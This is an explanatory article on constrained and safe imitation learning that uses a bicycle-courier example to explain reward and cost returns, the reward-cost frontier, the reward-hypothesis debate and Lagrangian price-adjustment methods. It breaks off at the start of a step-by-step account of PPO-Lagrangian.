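# Reward and constraint cost in safe imitation learning

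## Rewards, costs and demonstrations

Safe imitation learning is a part of machine learning in which an agent, usually a robot or a program that steers one, learns a task from recordings of someone who does it without breaking the rules. It draws on two older fields. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure success. Imitation learning trains an agent to behave like a demonstrator, the person or program in the recordings. When the task has rules, the agent also has a cost, which is a running total for its violations. An agent can have both a high reward and a high cost. For example, a delivery robot may be fast because it steers well, or because it breaks a rule by cutting through flower beds, which adds to its cost.

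### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of time steps. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its position, speed and sensor readings) and takes an action $a_t$, such as a push on the left wheel. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

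The reward return of a policy is the total reward it earns over an episode, on average:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ the return is a plain sum.

For example, a bicycle courier can take three routes from the depot to a customer across a town with a crowded market square in the middle. The route straight across the square earns a reward of 10, a street that crosses one corner of the square earns 9, and the ring road earns 6, because slower deliveries earn less. A policy here assigns a probability to each route. A courier who tosses a coin to choose between the corner street and the ring road has a reward return of 7.5.

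Now add the rule that nobody should ride in the square, and let each time step spent riding there cost 1. The straight route takes four such steps, the corner street one and the ring road none. This turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process: the same states, actions and rewards, plus a separate cost signal $c(s,a)$ and a limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the paper behind a widely used collection of simulated test tasks, give the standard form. The cost return follows the same recipe as the reward return,

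$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the aim is to

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Their definition allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must then meet all of them. If $d$ rises step by step, the best attainable reward return at each value traces a curve called the frontier.

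Both the averaging and the discounting in $J_C$ matter when reading results. With a limit of 0.5, the coin-tossing courier is feasible because half the deliveries cost 1 and half cost nothing, yet every delivery by the corner street exceeds the limit on its own. Ji and colleagues train with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, so a violation at step 500 weighs less than one per cent of the same violation at the start. Published scores usually leave the discount out. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* adds up reward and cost separately over the episode, and Ji and colleagues compare episode costs with a limit of 25.

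### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A small robot on a flat floor has to reach one goal after another until time runs out, while avoiding circular hazard zones. The designer could do without a cost signal and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, but would then have to decide how large the penalty should be. If each goal is worth 1 point and a short cut through a hazard saves enough time to reach one more goal, any penalty below 1 point leaves the short cut worthwhile. If the penalty is very large, every attempt to move near a hazard ends in a heavy loss early in training, when the robot still steers badly, and standing still becomes the best policy it can find. The right penalty depends on the layout of the floor, the value of a goal and the robot's skill, and the designer has to choose it before knowing how these will affect what the robot learns.

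OpenAI made this argument in 2019 when it released Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. The company told VentureBeat (2019) that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the penalty for a collision at the start of training and never changes it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement traces the difficulty to the reward function, which has to describe everything about the agent's eventual behaviour and so settle every trade-off between competing aims in advance. In the announcement's example, a self-driving car is rewarded for getting from A to B quickly, with traffic safety standards as a constraint.

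With a cost limit, the designer does not have to decide how much reward a violation is worth, but must still decide how much violation to tolerate, which people can often judge directly. Many constrained methods still penalize violations by subtracting the cost, weighted by a multiplier, from the reward, but they adjust the multiplier during training until the policy meets the limit.

Keeping reward and cost separate also makes an agent easier to judge. The Safety-Gymnasium software returns both numbers at every time step. If it reported only reward minus cost, a total of 5 could come from a robot that reached five goals safely or from one that reached thirty and incurred a cost of 25.

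### Learning from a demonstrator

Sometimes nobody can write down the cost function. A skilled driver keeps a sensible distance from a wobbling cyclist without being able to state the rule, and a courier may avoid the square out of local habit. Imitation learning starts from what such people do, recorded as trajectories, which are sequences of states with the action the demonstrator took in each. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from safe demonstrations without access to the cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros collected demonstrations by having humans steer simulated robots from a keyboard, and trained every method on the same 40 trajectories for each task.

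Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation. It treats the recordings as a set of questions with known answers, where the state is the question and the demonstrator's action is the answer, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning:

$$\min_\pi\; -\!\!\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

with $\mathcal{D}$ the recorded pairs. If the courier took the ring road on all 40 recorded days, the fitted policy will take it with a probability close to 1. Cloning needs no reward, no cost and no practice runs. Its weak point is any state that the recordings lack, because there the policy has to guess from whatever recorded states look similar, and a small steering error is enough to bring a robot into such a state.

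Adversarial imitation lets the agent practise and trains two models against each other, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier $\phi(s,a)$ that learns to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the agent. The agent earns reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Given equal amounts of data from the demonstrator and the agent, the best possible discriminator outputs the pair's frequency in the demonstrator's data divided by the sum of its frequencies in both sets. If the demonstrator always leaves the depot by the ring road and the agent does so half the time, taking the ring road scores $1/(1+0.5)$, or two thirds, and taking the market square scores 0. As the agent shifts towards the ring road, that road's score falls to one half, at which point the discriminator can only guess. The best-known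 method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Papadopoulos and Vouros use a version named SAC-GAIL, in which a discriminator supplies the reward and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy.

### Occupancy and support

The frequencies in that example have a formal counterpart. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, discounted over time:

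$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a\mid \pi)$$

With $\gamma=1$, $\rho_\pi$ is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair per episode. Ji and colleagues define a similar measure over states only, scaled by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to 1. Multiplying their measure by $\pi(a\mid s)$ and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $\rho_\pi$.

The occupancy measure is useful because both returns are weighted sums over it. The expected cost at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times its cost. Discount each of these, add them up over $t$, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

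$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$$

(For a robot with continuous positions, an integral replaces the sum.) The coin-tossing courier spends an average of half a time step per delivery in the square, and each such step costs 1, so the sum is 0.5, as before. Replacing $c$ with $r$ gives $J_R$. A policy therefore affects either score only through its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward and incur the same cost, whatever the cost function is.

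The demonstrator's support is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the demonstrator visits with positive probability. The choice matters because a state can be in the support when a pair containing it is not. For example, if a courier always takes the ring road, the depot is in the support, but the pair "at the depot, turn towards the square" is not. Papadopoulos and Vouros use one symbol for both sets, and the discriminator in SafeQIL uses only states.

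Being outside the support also does not make a state unsafe. The corner street lies outside the ring-road courier's support, yet riding on most of it incurs no constraint cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the states that their demonstrator did not visit as probably unsafe, a cautious assumption that will sometimes be wrong. The learner also has to estimate the support, because forty episodes show only a sample of it. A robot with continuous positions almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner has to estimate which new states are close enough to the recorded ones to count as inside the support.

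### Who sees what

Learning problems with rewards and costs differ in which of the two signals reaches the learner.

| Setting | Reward | Cost | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | seen | seen | both signals, and the cost limit |
| Learning under a hidden constraint | seen | hidden | the reward, and demonstrations that respect the constraint |
| Imitation alone | hidden | hidden | demonstrations |

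SafeQIL belongs in the middle row. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded the cost of each step, but SafeQIL's updates do not use it. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, belongs in the same row. It first estimates the hidden constraint from the demonstrations and then trains a policy to obey the estimate. Behavioural cloning and SAC-GAIL belong in the bottom row, but methods in that row can do more than copy the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros mention CoCoRL, which uses demonstrations with unknown rewards to work out a set of safe behaviours that can carry over to new tasks.

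In the middle row, the agent sees the reward but not the cost. It has a reason to leave the demonstrator's path, because the straight route across the square has a reward of 10 and the ring road has a reward of 6. The only evidence against crossing the square is that the demonstrator never went there.

### The four test tasks

Papadopoulos and Vouros ran their experiments on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each name consists of the robot, the task and a difficulty level. Level 0 has no costs, and levels 1 and 2 add things to avoid. Point is a simple robot on a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third wheel that rolls freely, so it must coordinate the two motors even to drive straight.

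| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | moving nearer to a goal; reaching it | entering any of 8 hazards | 1,000 |
| PointCircle2 | circling fast and close to a marked circle | going outside 4 boundary walls | 500 |
| CarButton1 | moving nearer to the highlighted button; pressing it | pressing a wrong button; touching any of 4 moving "gremlins"; entering any of 4 hazards | 1,000 |
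| CarPush2 | moving nearer to a box; moving the box nearer to a goal; delivering it | entering any of 4 hazards; touching any of 4 pillars | 1,000 |

Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the reward for approach at each step of the goal task as $(D_{\text{last}}-D_{\text{now}})\beta$, where $D$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Over a whole approach, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total is the starting distance minus the final one, multiplied by $\beta$. A robot that begins at a distance of 2 therefore collects $2\beta$ on its way to the goal whether it drives straight through a hazard or goes around. The detour takes longer, however, so the robot reaches fewer goals in a 1,000-step episode. A score can fall below zero if the robot moves away from its goal and stays away, because it then loses more reward than it gains. Inside a hazard, the cost grows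 as the robot nears the centre, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation.

Reward and cost conflict more directly in the circle task. Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle* page defines the reward as the robot's speed around the centre divided by one plus its distance from the marked circle, so the path with the highest reward follows that circle. Parts of the circle lie beyond walls that the robot can drive through. Ji and colleagues describe the two-wall version, in which each step beyond the walls incurs a cost of 1 and the best permitted path follows straight segments inside the boundary instead of the circle. PointCircle2 adds a second pair of walls across the other axis.

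The two Car tasks require more manipulation of objects. In CarButton1, when the robot presses the right button, another becomes the goal. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* page, the environment then blanks the robot's goal sensor and suspends the cost for touching buttons for ten steps, which gives the robot time to back away from the button it just pressed, now a wrong one. In CarPush2, the reward depends on a box that the robot can move only by pushing. Safety-Gymnasium's *Push* page lists separate rewards for driving up to the box and for bringing it towards the goal, so an agent can earn some reward without delivering the box.

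In PointGoal1, the robot still senses the hazards when the cost is hidden. It has 16 distance readings for the goal, 16 for the hazards and 16 for a vase. At this level the hazards carry a cost and the vase does not, but their readings have the same form, so a learner without the cost signal can only infer which of the two to avoid from the demonstrator's behaviour. PointCircle2 is harder in this respect because its 16 task readings cover only the circle, not the walls.

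## What is traded when reward is set against cost

In each of the four test tasks, a robot that avoids the cost loses some time or speed, and therefore some reward. The frontier, which is the best attainable reward at each cost limit, measures this loss of reward. Nobody can calculate the frontier exactly for a robot with continuous positions, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough for the bicycle courier.

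### The courier's frontier

Suppose the next customer lives farther away, so detours take longer. The courier now has four routes, including an alley with steps that comes out in the middle of the square.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: straight across the square | 10 | 4 |
| Middle: the corner street | 7 | 1 |
| Safe: the ring road | 5 | 0 |
| Poor: the alley with steps | 3 | 2 |

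If the courier has to take the same route every day, the best choice under a cost limit of 2 is the middle route, which uses only half of the allowed cost. A courier who chooses at random can use all of it by taking the middle route with probability 2/3 and the fast route with probability 1/3, which gives an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 8.

The same method works at every limit. Up to $d=1$, the courier takes the middle route with probability $d$ and the safe route otherwise, for a reward of $5(1-d)+7d=5+2d$. From $d=1$ to $d=4$, the courier takes the fast route with probability $(d-1)/3$ and the middle route otherwise, for a reward of $7+3(d-1)/3=6+d$. Mixing the safe and fast routes directly gives only $5+1.25d$, which is lower everywhere in between. The frontier is therefore

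$$F(d)=\begin{cases}5+2d & 0\le d\le 1\\ 6+d & 1\le d\le 4\\ 10 & d\ge 4\end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve is the reward that the courier gives up to remove one more unit of cost. Starting from the fast route, removing each of the first three units lowers the reward by 1, and removing the last lowers it by 2. A courier who extrapolated from the first three units would expect a reward of 6 at zero cost but would get 5.

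The poor route is not part of this trade-off because the middle route has a higher reward and a lower cost. A policy is dominated if another policy does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Sometimes only a mixture of policies dominates a policy. If the town opened a route with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 2, no single route would dominate it, but the mixture above would, because it has a reward of 8 at the same cost.

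### Why the frontier is concave

The courier's frontier rises steeply at first and then more gently. It is concave, so a straight line between two of its points never runs above it. The frontier is concave in every constrained Markov decision process in which policies may randomise, because the problem is a linear programme that maximises one weighted sum subject to limits on others.

Both returns are weighted sums over the occupancy measure, so the trick is to choose the occupancy measure first and work out the policy afterwards. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) traces this step to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s$, the programme is

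$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The last line requires the visits to a state to equal the episodes that start there plus the discounted transitions into it. Any $\rho$ that meets this requirement belongs to the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. For episodes of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses a similar programme that counts the visits at each time step separately.

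Concavity takes only a few more lines. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, take the best occupancy measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ at two limits $d_1$ and $d_2$ and form the mixture $w\rho_1+(1-w)\rho_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The mixture obeys the bookkeeping rule because the rule is linear, so some policy has it as its occupancy measure. Its cost is at most $wd_1+(1-w)d_2$ and its reward is $wF(d_1)+(1-w)F(d_2)$. The best policy at the intermediate limit does at least as well, so

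$$F(wd_1+(1-w)d_2)\ \ge\ wF(d_1)+(1-w)F(d_2).$$

Mixing two policies' occupancy measures is different from averaging their actions at each junction. Suppose a short cut needs a turn at the bakery and another at the church. One policy makes both turns, and the other goes straight on at both, so it never reaches the church. A courier who averages the two policies turns at the bakery half the time and, on reaching the church, turns there half the time, so only a quarter of the deliveries complete the short cut. The mixed occupancy measure gives a better policy, which turns at the bakery half the time and always turns at the church, because only the first policy reaches it.

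A neural network may not be able to represent the mixed policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state, the occupancy measure (scaled to sum to 1) is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is $100\epsilon$, so the guarantee is weak unless the network is very accurate. The theorem also concerns the best policies that exist, and training may fail to find them, so the scores of trained agents can trace a curve with dents in it.

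### Randomising in practice

A courier can carry out a mixture of routes by picking one at random each morning and keeping to it, or a delivery firm can send a third of its couriers one way and the rest another. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, cites a result from Altman's book that with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states, so a courier with one constraint can act optimally while randomising at no more than one junction.

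Even choosing each day's route at random can be hard to defend. A stallholder whom the courier knocks over on a fast-route day will not be satisfied to hear that a random draw chose the route and that the monthly average was within the limit. Szepesvári makes the same point about websites and autonomous driving. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choices reproducible, but they do not settle who is accountable or how to explain a particular choice. Avoiding randomness, however, can lower the reward. At a limit of 3.9, the courier who sticks to one route earns 7 instead of 9.9. In larger problems, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case. Eugene Feinberg proved this by linking the question to the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once.

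The right amount of randomising also depends on where episodes begin, whereas without a constraint one policy would be best from every start. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts on the left or the right and maximises one score while keeping the average of a second score at 0 or above. Only the first step counts. Starting on the right adds 1 to both scores. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, which adds 1 to the first score and takes 1 from the second. If 60 per cent of episodes start on the left, the other 40 per cent add enough to the second score for the agent to move in two thirds of its left starts. If 80 per cent start on the left, it can move in only a quarter of them.

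### Agents on the frontier and agents below it

Results tables usually give one reward and one cost for each agent. The difference in reward between two agents can reflect poor choices as well as the reward given up to reduce cost. For example, a courier who rides the ring road on half the days and the alley with steps on the other half gets a reward of 4 at a cost of 1. The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, so this courier gets six units less reward for a cost that is three units lower. On the frontier, the same cut in cost reduces reward by only three units, because the middle route earns 7 at a cost of 1. The courier loses the other three units through a poor choice of routes.

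An agent on the frontier has to give up reward to lower its cost, as the courier on the middle route does, but an agent below the frontier can improve both scores at once. For example, the courier who uses the alley could instead ride the ring road every day and earn 5 at no cost. The ratio of cost removed to reward lost does not distinguish these cases because it is calculated only from the two agents' scores, not from what else was possible.

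For a simulated robot, a researcher can show that an agent is below the frontier by finding another agent with more reward and less cost. Two other agents can also show this if the agent lies below the straight line joining their scores, because a mixture of the two then beats it. The scores have to be averaged over enough episodes to distinguish the gap from noise. Failing to find a better agent proves very little, because all the agents compared may be badly trained.

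### Four readings of "low cost"

Two agents with the same average cost can differ in how often they have a bad episode and in how much cost they incurred while learning. Suppose two couriers both average a cost of 1 per delivery after learning. The steady courier takes the middle route every day, while the gambler takes the fast route with probability 1/4 and the ring road otherwise. During the 200 days of learning, the steady courier tried out the fast route and the gambler took the ring road.

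| Reading of "low cost" | Steady courier | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per delivery after training | 1 | 1 |
| Share of deliveries that cost more than 1 | none | 1 in 4 |
| Share of deliveries with zero cost at every step | none | 3 in 4 |
| Total cost during the 200 days of training | 800 | 0 |

Both couriers are feasible if the limit of 1 applies to average cost. If every delivery has to stay within 1, only the steady courier is feasible. If no step may incur a cost, both fail, although the gambler incurs none on most days. The steady courier's reward return is 7 and the gambler's is 6.25, so the gambler is below the frontier for average cost, but may still be the better choice for a town that measures cost by the number of days on which anyone rides through its market.

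The average cost does limit how often bad episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes with a cost of $k$ or more can be at most $J_C/k$, where $J_C$ is the undiscounted average. For an average of 1 and $k=4$, this gives one quarter, which is exactly the gambler's share of such episodes. The bound is loose, though. With the limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues use, half of all episodes could have a cost of 50. Researchers who want more control can limit the probability of a costly episode (a chance constraint) or the cost of each step. The average itself rules out costly episodes only when its limit is zero.

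Constraint cost during training matters little in a simulator, where a robot in a hazard zone harms nobody. Ji and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world because some things, such as people and machines working together, are hard to simulate. Theoretical work that counts cost during training often bounds the total violation over all training episodes. Szepesvári reports that with the algorithms in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020), this total grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. A hundred times as many episodes then leads to about ten times as much violation, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero while the total keeps rising.

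### One reward or two signals

If constraint cost can be expressed in units of reward, it seems that a designer could subtract it from the reward and drop the limit. This idea rests on the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. A constraint would then be a weighted preference like any other.

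Szepesvári argues that this fails even when the designer knows the right price, and the courier example shows why. At a limit of 2, the marginal price is 1. If the courier is charged 1 for each unit of cost, the fast route is worth $10-4=6$ and the middle route $7-1=6$, so the two tie, as does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. A slightly higher price makes the middle route best every day, with an average cost of 1. A slightly lower price makes the fast route best every day, with an average cost of 4. No fixed price makes the mixture that earns 8 at a cost of 2 the only best choice. This problem does not arise at the corners of the frontier. With a limit of 1, for example, any price between 1 and 2 makes the middle route the only best choice.

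Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that involves no harm or danger. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a coin at every choice solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place. Giving each region a fixed weight does not solve it. If one region has the higher weight, the agent has no reason to visit the other, and if both weights equal the reward for the place in between, every policy scores the same. The paper therefore lets the weights change while the agent acts, so that a neglected region becomes more valuable. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show more generally, in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, that a class of goals that includes constrained problems cannot be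 expressed by a fixed reward that depends only on the state and action.

Paternain and colleagues view weights more favorably, showing that they trace the same frontier as limits, but still prefer limits because the right weight is hard to choose in advance. Their result is compatible with Szepesvári's. A weight of 1 yields every point on the courier's frontier between the middle and fast routes, but it does not determine which one to choose.

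In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) prove that a single reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth concerns how an earlier event affects preferences about what follows. Constrained objectives can violate two of the first four, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues do not claim that one reward can reproduce a constrained problem.

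One of these is independence: if you prefer A to B, you should still prefer A when someone mixes both options with the same third option in the same proportions. Under a limit of 1, the courier prefers the middle route to the fast route, which is not feasible. Now mix each of them with the ring road, using the ring road on three days out of four. The middle-route mixture earns 5.5 at a cost of 0.25. The fast-route mixture earns 6.25 at a cost of 1, which is feasible, so the preference reverses. The other axiom is continuity, which requires a break-even point between a better and a worse option. The courier prefers the middle route to the ring road and the ring road to the fast route, but adding even a small chance of the fast route to the middle route breaks the limit. The mixture therefore goes from better than the ring road to worse without ever being equal to it. (The example of continuity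 that Bowling and colleagues print does not quite work, because it treats as infeasible an outcome that meets the constraint according to their own table. The courier's case supports the claim all the same.)

So the two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about whether a limit expresses a goal at all. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Their conclusion is persuasive if the limit is a proxy for harm. Each ride through the square endangers the same people however many days the courier spends on the ring road, so it is odd for the safe days to make a dangerous one acceptable, and a fixed penalty for each ride describes the harm better. The conclusion is much less persuasive if the limit is a permit, a budget or a promise to the town. The rule then concerns the total, and an extra delivery bonus does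 not justify exceeding it.

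## Lagrangian methods: cost as an adjustable price

No fixed price made the courier's cost exactly equal the limit of 2. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the price during training, raising it while the agent's cost return is above the limit and lowering it while the return is below. The technique dates back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, and the price λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. These methods are the usual baseline in safe reinforcement learning, partly because they require few additions to an ordinary learning algorithm.

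### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines the reward return, the cost return and the limit in one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

Suppose the agent plays a game against an inspector. The agent picks a policy to make this number high, and the inspector, having seen the policy, picks $\lambda$ to make it low. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the inspector can make the number as low as she likes by raising $\lambda$. If the policy is feasible, the bracket is zero or negative, so she can do no better than $\lambda=0$, and the agent keeps $J_R$. The agent therefore does best by picking the feasible policy with the highest $J_R$, which solves the original constrained problem.

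Lagrangian methods reverse the order of play. The inspector first sets a price $\lambda$, and the agent then chooses the best policy at that price. The agent's problem is now ordinary reinforcement learning with no cost limit and a reward of $r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a)$ at each step, so any standard algorithm can be applied. (The leftover term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.) The inspector's problem is to find the price that minimizes the agent's best result, $\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$, and is called the dual problem.

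Training alternates between the two players. The policy moves to increase $\mathcal{L}$ at the current price. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to λ is $-(J_C-d)$, so the inspector lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by moving the price in the direction of the excess cost:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price stops at zero because a negative price would pay the agent to incur cost.

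### The courier at a limit of 0.5

Suppose the town sets a limit of 0.5, the price starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. At price λ, the fast route is worth $10-4\lambda$, the middle route $7-\lambda$ and the safe route 5. The fast route is best up to a price of 1, the middle route between 1 and 2, and the safe route above 2. The courier makes one delivery per update and chooses the safer route in a tie.

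| Update | Price before the update | Route | Cost minus limit | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0, 0.35, 0.70 | fast | 3.5 | +0.35 |
| 4 to 22 | 1.05 rising to 1.95 | middle | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| 23, 25, 27, … | 2.00 | safe | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 24, 26, 28, … | 1.95 | middle | 0.5 | +0.05 |

From update 23 on, the courier alternates between the ring road and the corner street. The average cost is 0.5, equal to the limit, and the average reward is 6, which is the frontier's reward at that limit. On any given day, though, the courier either incurs twice the allowed cost or earns a reward of only 5.

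The first 22 deliveries cost 31, while the limit allowed 11. Multiplying the excess of 20 by the step size of 0.1 gives the price of 2. As long as the price never hits zero, it is a running total of past excess, which is why Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory. A courier who starts at a price of 0 therefore has to overspend before the price can reach its proper level.

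A larger step size shortens this period but makes the price overshoot. With a step of 1, a single fast delivery raises the price to 3.5, and the courier then takes the ring road four times in a row before the price falls enough for it to choose the corner street. Starting from a higher price also reduces early violations, but Ji and colleagues note that the agent then explores more cautiously and may fail to learn the task.

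### When the price gives the same answer as the limit

Reversing the order of play can only help the agent, who now sees the price before choosing, so the dual problem never has a lower value than the constrained one. The difference between the two values is the duality gap. For the courier, the best Lagrangian value at each price is

$$\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\begin{cases}10-3.5\lambda & 0\le\lambda\le 1\\ 7-0.5\lambda & 1\le\lambda\le 2\\ 5+0.5\lambda & \lambda\ge 2\end{cases}$$

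The lowest point is 6, at a price of 2. The constrained problem also has the value 6, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has slack, meaning that its cost return is strictly below the limit. The theorem holds because the frontier is concave, even though neither return is a concave function of the policy. A price λ corresponds to a straight line of slope λ that touches the frontier from above, and the dual value at that price is the line's height at the limit $d$. If the frontier is concave, one of these lines touches it at $d$. Without randomisation, the courier's frontier would be a staircase with a height of 5 at a limit of 0.5. The lowest line there would still have a height of 6, leaving a gap of 1.

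Slack also keeps the price finite. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy whose cost is below the limit by an amount $\varphi$. At the best price $\lambda^*$, its Lagrangian value is $J_R(\hat\pi)+\lambda^*\varphi$, which cannot exceed the dual value $F(d)$. Hence

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{F(d)-J_R(\hat\pi)}{\varphi}.$$

The ring road has a slack of 0.5 and a reward of 5, so the courier's best price is at most $(6-5)/0.5=2$, and in this case it is exactly 2. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states the bound as 1 divided by the slack, which applies when the reward returns of any two policies differ by at most 1. If the limit is zero, no policy can have slack, because costs are never negative.

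For neural policies the gap may not vanish. For a network that matches any policy to within the error $\epsilon$ described earlier, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

$$(B_R+\lambda B_C)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest reward and cost of a single step and λ is the best price under a slightly tighter limit. With both maxima at 1, a price of 2, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 0.3. They admit that most networks in use do not meet the condition for any small $\epsilon$, since the output is usually just the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. A network of this kind cannot randomise between steering around a hazard and driving straight through it. If it aims between the two, it steers into the hazard's edge.

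In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with a probability of 99 per cent. The gap nearly disappeared when a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy at each price, and shrank more slowly when the agent took a single learning step per price. Grouping grid squares so that the policy had to treat them alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn the task.

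### The right price with the wrong policy

A duality gap of zero means that the two problems have the same value, but it does not determine which policy to use. At the correct price of 2, the middle and safe routes tie, just as the fast and middle routes did at a price of 1. A courier who takes the middle route every day therefore solves the priced problem optimally but incurs twice the allowed cost.

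Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that every solution of the constrained problem is among the best policies at the optimal price, but some of those best policies may not solve the constrained problem. They expect such cases to be common. Once the price is fixed, the problem is an ordinary one without a limit, so it always has a deterministic best policy. A constrained problem often has only randomised solutions, and these must then tie with the deterministic policy at the optimal price. Their example of an agent that divides its time between regions is an extreme case, because every policy ties at that price.

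The average of the courier's policies is optimal, but the last one is either infeasible or too cautious, depending on when training stops. A designer could save every policy and draw one at random for each episode, but this takes an impractical amount of storage for large networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not help either, because the resulting policy is not equivalent to drawing one of the saved policies at random.

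Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input, train it across many values of λ, and keep updating λ after training. They prove that the agent's long-run behaviour then meets the constraints with probability one, with a reward at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible excess. For the courier this allows a loss of $0.1\times 3.5^2/2$, or about 0.6, although the actual loss is zero. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The method needs a cost measurement in deployment. The agent also switches between policies, so the method doesn't help someone who needs every episode to be within the limit.

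### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

A neural network cannot reach the best policy immediately after each price change, so most practical versions take a few learning steps per price. The best known, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small, restricted steps. One round runs as follows.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and cost of every step.
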